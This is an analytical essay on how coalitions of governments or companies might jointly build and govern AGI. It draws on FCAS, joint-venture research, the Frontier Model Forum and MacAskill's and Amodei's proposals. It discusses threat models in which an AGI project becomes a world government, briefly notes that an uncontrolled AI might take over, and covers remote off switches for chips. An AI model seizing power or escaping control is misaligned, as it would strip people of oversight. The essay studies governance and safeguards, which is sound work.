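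Such restrictions are risky when production crosses borders. Pfizer said its vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries. If each of those countries had held back its supplies until its population was safe, the vaccine could not have been made.

Pfizer and BioNTech also had power, since they negotiated prices and delivery dates with each buyer. Rich countries ordered early and paid more, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. The companies had developed their vaccine in one year, but nobody had assigned or paid them to share it fairly.

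### A fighter with a leader who could be outvoted

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to replace their main fighters from about 2040. Spain joined in 2019. The system was to combine a new fighter, drones and a "combat cloud" to connect them. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) puts the cost at €100 billion.

The governments divided the work into "pillars", including the fighter, engine, drones and cloud. Each pillar had a lead company and a main partner, according to the Sénat's *Le système de combat aérien du futur*. Dassault was to lead the fighter, and Airbus the drones and cloud.

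Spain's arrival upset this balance, because Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained that his company was supposed to be in charge of the fighter but had only a third of the weight, while Airbus had two-thirds. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Éric Trappier* (2025), he complained that he had to negotiate constantly and could not give each job to the company he thought best for it. Julien, who mostly takes Dassault's side in *The Death of FCAS*, adds that disagreements went to the three countries' procurement agencies.

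Trappier preferred the way six countries had built nEUROn, an experimental stealth drone. France paid 51% of the cost and Dassault was clearly in charge. Each country got some of the work, but Dassault did not have to follow a strict fair-return rule in dividing it. By his account, the drone performed better than France had required, on a very small budget. He was not a neutral judge, and partners may accept a junior role more easily on one experimental drone than on an aircraft their air forces will fly for forty years. MacAskill's AGI project would give the United States 52% of the votes, close to France's share of nEUROn's funding, and allies might object for the same reason Germany did.

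The companies also fought over sharing knowledge. Airbus and Germany wanted each partner to be able to apply what it learned from the programme to later national projects. Trappier feared that Dassault would hand over decades of expertise and then have to compete against companies using it if the programme ended. Airbus accused Dassault of offering "black boxes". Orano can accept black-box centrifuges because it only wants to run them, but Airbus wanted to keep designing fighters.

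The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said in February 2026 that his air force did not currently need either ability, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). France replied that its nuclear requirement had been clear from the start.

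In June 2026 Merz and Macron gave up on the joint fighter. The three governments had committed about €3.4 billion, by Julien's account, and had no aircraft that could fly. In November the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies. He also said that the founders had given too little attention to organisation and contracts, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* (2026). Organisation and contracts were largely the governments' responsibility, as were the conflicting requirements.

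By the end of 2026 the partners were going separate ways:

- **France** is planning a national fighter that would fly conventional missions in 2040, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026).
- **Germany** expects to decide by the end of March 2027 between an Airbus-led project and the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan. AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026) reports that Pistorius worries German entry could delay the programme.
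- **The combat cloud** continues as a joint effort, because the countries' aircraft will still need to exchange information.

Leaving may be expensive for France. Its third of the €100 billion joint programme would have been about €33 billion, and that system included drones and a cloud as well as a fighter. Trappier says he could develop a national fighter for well below €50 billion, but *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (Großwald, 2026) reports that he told senators Dassault could not pay for one alone. The dispute had also spread to a joint drone programme. *SCAF's question mark* (Barone, 2026) explains that Airbus's leadership of that drone was part of the bargain that gave Dassault the fighter.

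In 1985, after similar arguments over leadership and carrier landings, France also left the talks that led to the Eurofighter. It built the Rafale instead. Both aircraft entered service in the early 2000s, so the joint project took about as long as the national one.

GCAP may be a better test of whether countries can develop a fighter together. Its three industrial partners each own a third of a joint company, Edgewing, which has authority over the design. The three governments put another £4.6 billion into the project in the summer of 2026, according to Boursorama's *Avion de combat* (2026). The aircraft is not due until 2035, so it is too early to tell whether the arrangement works.

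### How joint ventures end

Research on larger samples gives a better idea of what usually happens than these five famous cases. In 1991 Joel Bleeke and David Ernst of the consultancy McKinsey examined 49 cross-border alliances among large companies. About half (51%) succeeded for both partners, and a third failed for both. In more than three-quarters of the alliances that ended, one partner bought the business. Alliances with equal ownership succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 31% for those with unequal shares.

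Equal ownership is compatible with Trappier's demand for a leader, because owners with equal shares can still let one set of managers run the business. Urenco works this way, and so does Edgewing on paper. FCAS had no common management for its fighter.

A much larger 2004 study by Charles Dhanaraj and Paul Beamish covered 12,984 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Ventures were much more likely to close when the Japanese parent held only a small stake, while those in which it held more than 80% survived about as well as wholly owned subsidiaries. A small stake may give a partner too little reason to rescue a venture in trouble. This is a slight worry for MacAskill's plan, in which eight founding countries share 15%.

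Competition between partners is another common cause of failure. Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo studied 204 joint ventures in electronics and found that ventures were more likely to fail if the partners competed directly outside them. Dassault and Airbus sell rival fighters, so they fit this pattern, as would OpenAI and Anthropic if governments made them build AGI together.

Joint ventures can also end because they succeed. Bruce Kogut followed 92 manufacturing joint ventures and found in 1991 that one partner was more likely to buy out the other when their market grew faster than expected, but that an unexpectedly weak market did not make them more likely to dissolve the venture. If AGI partners behaved similarly, the risk of a takeover would be greatest just as the project began to work. A company can demand a price for its share, but no payment might be enough for a government that lost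 access to AGI.

Exit terms therefore affect a partnership long before anybody leaves. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a government could withdraw after ten years with a year's notice, and the rules on secrecy and safeguards would continue until the partners agreed on replacements. In FCAS, Dassault held back knowledge partly because it could not be sure what would happen to that knowledge after a break-up. An AGI treaty could require a departing member to delete its copy of a model, but the member's engineers would still know how they had trained it.

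### Building a technology and governing it

In most of the successful cases, someone had the authority to decide how the parts fitted together. ASML could reject a component, and Airbus's managers could eventually make every factory use compatible software, whereas ITER has to negotiate with its members over faulty parts. Airbus achieved this while keeping production spread across countries. Britain still makes most of its wings, but a single management now decides their design.

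These companies are good evidence that firms from several countries can build a difficult technology, but much weaker evidence that firms can govern one. States decided where ASML could sell its machines, who could learn Urenco's designs and which countries could export vaccines first. Companies governed mainly what states left to them, such as the price of a vaccine, and they usually made those decisions as sellers.

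### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

AI companies already have an organisation for working together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. All six are American. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

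The members do not have to build anything together, so they can avoid the arguments over who leads and who does which work that ended the FCAS fighter. They also have a lot to gain from warning each other. Suppose a trick for getting past safeguards works on all six companies' models, and each company has a 20% chance of discovering it before criminals do. If their discoveries are independent and they share them, each company's chance of knowing about the trick before criminals do rises from 20% to about 74% (1 − 0.8^6).

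Research on joint ventures suggests that companies in an AI coalition will find it harder to share anything that helps them compete. A company might report an attack by hackers within hours but keep quiet about a training method that makes its models both safer and more useful. Members may also fear the consequences of a report. The report by Amazon's researchers on Fable 5 led to the model's suspension, and a company that expects the same treatment has less reason to let its competitors look for flaws in its models.

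The Forum would have even more trouble slowing development down. If its members agreed to delay their next models, the agreement might count as a cartel under American competition law, and a developer outside the Forum could carry on. Congress could exempt safety agreements, much as it reduced the legal risks of joint research in 1984, but it would then need to make sure companies didn't use the exemption to keep prices high.

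Companies can go further and set up their own inspectors, as American nuclear utilities did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to inspect and grade every plant. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The utilities accepted this partly because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies are in a similar position, since an accident at one could turn the public against the others.

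Even so, the institute depended on the government. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. Then in 1987 the federal regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty, and shut the plant down. The institute's criticisms carried much more weight after that, and the utility's leaders soon left. The Forum could adopt the inspections and grades by itself, but it would need a government to threaten a shutdown.

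## Does a coalition restrain power or concentrate it among its members?

A government that can threaten a shutdown could use the same power to take the technology for itself or keep it from everyone else. Supporters of coalitions think several governments would be less likely than one to abuse that power, because they would watch each other. Critics reply that governments can restrain each other and still dominate everyone outside the group.

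### How an AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill thinks the first organisation to build AGI might become a world government without anybody planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the argument as unfinished work with weakly held conclusions. It has five conditions:

1. Developers can make an AGI do what they want. Otherwise the AI itself might take over.
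2. The project's board has the last word on the AGI's instructions, including when the written rules are unclear or need changing.
3. The AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, mostly without help from outsiders.
4. The project's lead becomes overwhelming before anyone can stop it. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army or disarm its rivals without bloodshed.
5. The project keeps this power. It could give it away, for example by publishing the model's weights, but that would be its own choice.

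If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%, which would still be alarming for an outcome that might be permanent. These figures are invented, but they show how modest disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

The third and fourth conditions are the most doubtful. Chinese developers are about seven months behind American ones. If the leader's research suddenly sped up tenfold while its rivals' did not, the leader would make almost six years' worth of progress in those seven months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks a country even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But factories and robots take time to build, and a country with nuclear submarines could threaten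 the leader without any AGI.

A coalition would weaken some of these threats. Forethought notes that a coalition would have more military power than one state, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. It is therefore more likely than a single country to become a world government, though its members may be better able to stop any one of them from controlling it.

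A company is the least likely to concentrate power, because its own government could seize it first. MacAskill still prefers a government-led project, because he thinks a company would be worse at holding political power and that a late government seizure would produce a hurried national project without allies.

### Would the members restrain each other?

MacAskill's case for several governments rests partly on a calculation. He supposes that a democracy's leader has a 20% chance, at any one time, of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to conspire instead of one, and their intentions are independent, the risk falls from 20% to 0.16% (0.2⁴). Over ten changes of leadership, the chance of at least one dangerous period is 89% with one country in control and 1.6% with four.

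The figure of 0.16% is the chance that four particular leaders all want an autocracy. A coalition of nine is less safe if any four of them could take over:

| How many of nine leaders could take over together | Chance that enough of them want to |
|---|---|
| Any four | 8.6% |
| Any five | 2.0% |
| Any six | 0.3% |

The number of members therefore matters less than the number who have to agree. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, so his calculation would give a risk of 20% for any abuse that counted as an ordinary decision.

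Leaders' intentions are also not independent. A war or an attack could make several governments want emergency powers at once. If there were a 5% chance of a shock that affected all of them, the total risk could not fall below 5%, however many members the coalition had, though that would still be much better than 20%.

The calculation covers only the danger that the project becomes an autocracy, not the danger that its members agree to exploit outsiders. Democracies can do that too. Britain, France and the Netherlands all had elected parliaments at home while they ruled colonies.

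### If one member has most of the computers

Votes matter less if one member can ignore them. Once AI can do most cognitive work, how much work a government can do depends on how many chips it has. Suppose a project has 10 million chips, 8 million of them in one country, and the coalition breaks up. Even if every member leaves with a copy of the model, that country can run four times as many copies as the others combined.

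Only the host's leader would have to want a takeover, so without other safeguards the risk would return to 20%. If kill switches and split encryption keys stopped three attempts in four, the risk would be 5%, about thirty times what MacAskill calculates for four governments.

His plan would put only half of the project's data centres in the United States. But the US government could commandeer private data centres on its territory, including those that normally run models for customers. A limit on the host's share would have to include these too.

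MacAskill also wants the first arrangement to expire after a few years, as Intelsat's did, so that members can design a better one with AGI's help. But Intelsat's members still needed each other when they renegotiated, whereas a host with superintelligence might carry on after the deadline. An expiry date would be more useful if the chips stopped working unless enough members renewed their permission.

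### A cartel with inspectors

A coalition that bans outsiders from developing AGI resembles a cartel, a group of suppliers that agree to limit competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this charge about companies, arguing that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI would help Anthropic because small firms could not afford to follow the rules.

A cartel of governments could be much stronger than a cartel of companies. Ordinary cartels often fail because members secretly sell more than they promised or because new competitors appear. The coalition's inspectors would catch members who cheat, and its chip controls would keep competitors out. But it would need the same inspectors and controls to prevent a dangerous training run, so it could not give up its market power without weakening its safety rules.

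How a coalition treats outside applicants would show whether its ban on training was mainly for safety. If a Brazilian laboratory met every standard required of the coalition's own developer and was still refused permission to train a model, the ban would be protecting a monopoly. MacAskill's plan allows approved training runs outside the project, but the project would rule on applications from its potential competitors. An independent body should probably do that instead.

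*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats concentration of power as one of the main dangers of international limits, especially limits that let safety research continue, because somebody has to choose which researchers may keep working with the most advanced models. A complete halt would involve fewer such choices. The other main danger the essay discusses is that restraint could give authoritarian governments the lead, so loosening the limits is not an easy solution.

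Companies could also gain influence over their inspectors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation. An AI agency would depend on a few companies for experts and information. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Accenture may do the job well, but it could lose a very large client if it writes a strict report. Governments could pay the evaluators instead, though the biggest contributor might then threaten to withhold its money.

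### Off switches in many hands

One proposal would give many sovereign states the power to stop AI development, including development by an international body they had set up. The body would gather most of the advanced chips into a few supervised sites far from cities and develop AI there for its members. It could use its best models only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. If a state broke the rules, the body would first restrict its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to chips. Each step would need a larger majority than the one before.

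The states would also have their own controls. About 30% of them could switch off the chips remotely, even if the body objected. In an extreme case, a single state could destroy a site with missiles. The proposal extends "mutual assured AI malfunction", an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expected great powers to sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival dominance over them.

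The 30% rule is a sensible compromise between giving each state a veto and requiring a majority vote. Suppose there are 20 members, and each has a 5% chance per year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as blackmail. If any member could act alone, the chance of at least one abusive shutdown would be 64% each year. If six members (30%) had to act together and each decided independently, an abusive shutdown would happen about once in 3,000 years. However, a bloc of six allies could still force a shutdown at any time.

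The rule would also give small states more power than most plans for a joint project do. The missiles would not give them more power, because few countries can hit a data centre in Nevada, and an attack on one could start a nuclear war. The United States would also have to let a group of foreign governments turn off most of its AI, and there is no sign in its current policy that it would.

The body's own power would also have to grow as better training methods reduced the computation needed to train a dangerous model. If the amount needed halved every year, after ten years the body would have to control computers about a thousandth as powerful as those it controlled at first, and many universities and ordinary companies could need its permission for their research.

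### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The dispute over membership sharpened in June 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and help defend each other. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

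He argues that powerful AI will be the main source of military strength and could make repression permanent, so democracies should have it first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. That is true, but less reassuring if the government is about to gain overwhelming military superiority. The same fear would apply to a democracy whose leaders ignored its courts.

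Amodei's coalition would do little to restrain its largest member, the United States. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the United States could abandon the common rules at any time. To qualify, members would also need safeguards similar to those he recommends for America, such as limits on autonomous weapons and on the government's use of bulk personal data. He says American law still lets the government buy such data, so the United States might not qualify at the start. The essay does not say who would judge this. His company, Anthropic, would also profit from rules that keep chips from its Chinese competitors, but his argument could still be right.

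In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a criticism from the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that global dangers need institutions with global reach, because inspectors have to go where the risks are and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that developing countries appear in the essay he criticises only as recipients of benefits, though their weak hospitals and cyber defences leave them badly exposed. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, the most exposed countries to help write the testing standards, and a body broader than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

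Ryan is persuasive about legitimacy, but his nuclear precedent is weaker than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included rivals partly by letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Ryan concedes that verification is difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons after about a decade of negotiations. Even with a seat at the UN, inspectors would need China's consent to enter a Chinese data centre.

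Countries outside the leading group want access to the technology, freedom to trade with both sides, and a say in the rules, and a coalition could grant some of these without the others. The demand for access was visible in 2024, when more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN that called for help in building AI capacity in poorer countries. China has since proposed its own cooperation organisation. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* predicts that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will refuse to choose a bloc. Supplying these countries with cheap chips would not give them a say in the rules.

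### What changed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) partly changed his position. The first two steps of his September plan are evaluators inside companies and coordination among democracies. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a full pause. The June essay proposed no such agreement with countries outside the coalition.

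In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His plan therefore now treats China as a negotiating partner, but still not as a member that would receive chips.

The two aims are hard to combine because China would have to slow down while America tried to preserve or widen its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, but it supported cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests that talks should emphasise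 what both countries could lose. That approach would suit the lowest level of Amodei's plan, because neither government wants terrorists to have a new virus.

### People covered and influence held

The groups in this dispute differ greatly in size. The shares below are approximate and use UN population estimates and IMF output figures at market exchange rates, both for 2025.

| Group | Share of world population | Share of world output | Who can block a decision |
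|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 4% | 26% | The US government |
| Nine founders in MacAskill's plan | 9% | 44% | The United States, or any four founders on major matters |
| First 20 countries to sign the September call | 6% | 15% | Nobody, since the call binds no one |
| All 193 UN members | Over 99% | About 99% | Any of five permanent members in the Security Council |

Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries would reduce the founders' share of world output to under 30%. The September signatories include more than twice as many countries as the founders but have fewer people. If the United States joined them, the group would have about 10% of the world's people and 42% of its output, close to the founders' shares. Its members would include Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye.

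These percentages show how many people live in the member countries, not how much influence they have. New Zealanders would belong to the founding group, but their government could never change an ordinary decision. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.46 billion. Chinese citizens count towards the UN's total even though they can't vote out the government that represents them, and the same is true in some countries that signed the September call.

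MacAskill uses population to argue against making the project a global democracy. He says that going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while including everyone multiplies it by only about ten more. But the founding group only doubles the number represented by the United States alone, so by this measure it is barely better. His case for including allies therefore has to rest on their ability to restrain the US government.

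He also fears that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project, which is much lower but doesn't guarantee that a coalition of them would reject authoritarian rule.

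### Consent and results

An institution can claim legitimacy because the people under it agreed to its authority, or because it serves them well. The UN has the strongest claim based on consent, since nearly every government belongs to it, though governments can consent to things their citizens oppose. The United States, acting alone, has at most the consent of its own voters.

How much consent a coalition needs depends on what it does to outsiders. A group that only sets conditions for selling AI in its own markets can reasonably rely on its members' agreement. MacAskill's project would go much further and cut countries off from AI trade if they kept training frontier models. If Kenya accepted those terms because it couldn't do without the technology, its acceptance would be weak evidence of consent.

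Nobody has governed transformative AI yet, so the second comparison is more speculative. The United States can act fastest and reaches the most developers, but it has little reason to protect foreigners when that requires sacrifices. A UN body would probably struggle to act against any of the five permanent members. A coalition that included the United States and set only testing and reporting rules would probably handle accidents and misuse best. It could share scarce experts without creating a monopoly.

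A joint AGI project could do better than that coalition if it prevented a race, or much worse if its members abused their control. People can judge an institution's results only after it has acted, so they need a way to change it afterward. Members could leave a bad testing agency and rely on their own regulators. Outsiders could do much less about a project with superintelligence unless they held an off switch or still made something it needed. MacAskill proposes giving them part of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty, but they would depend on the project to honor both commitments.
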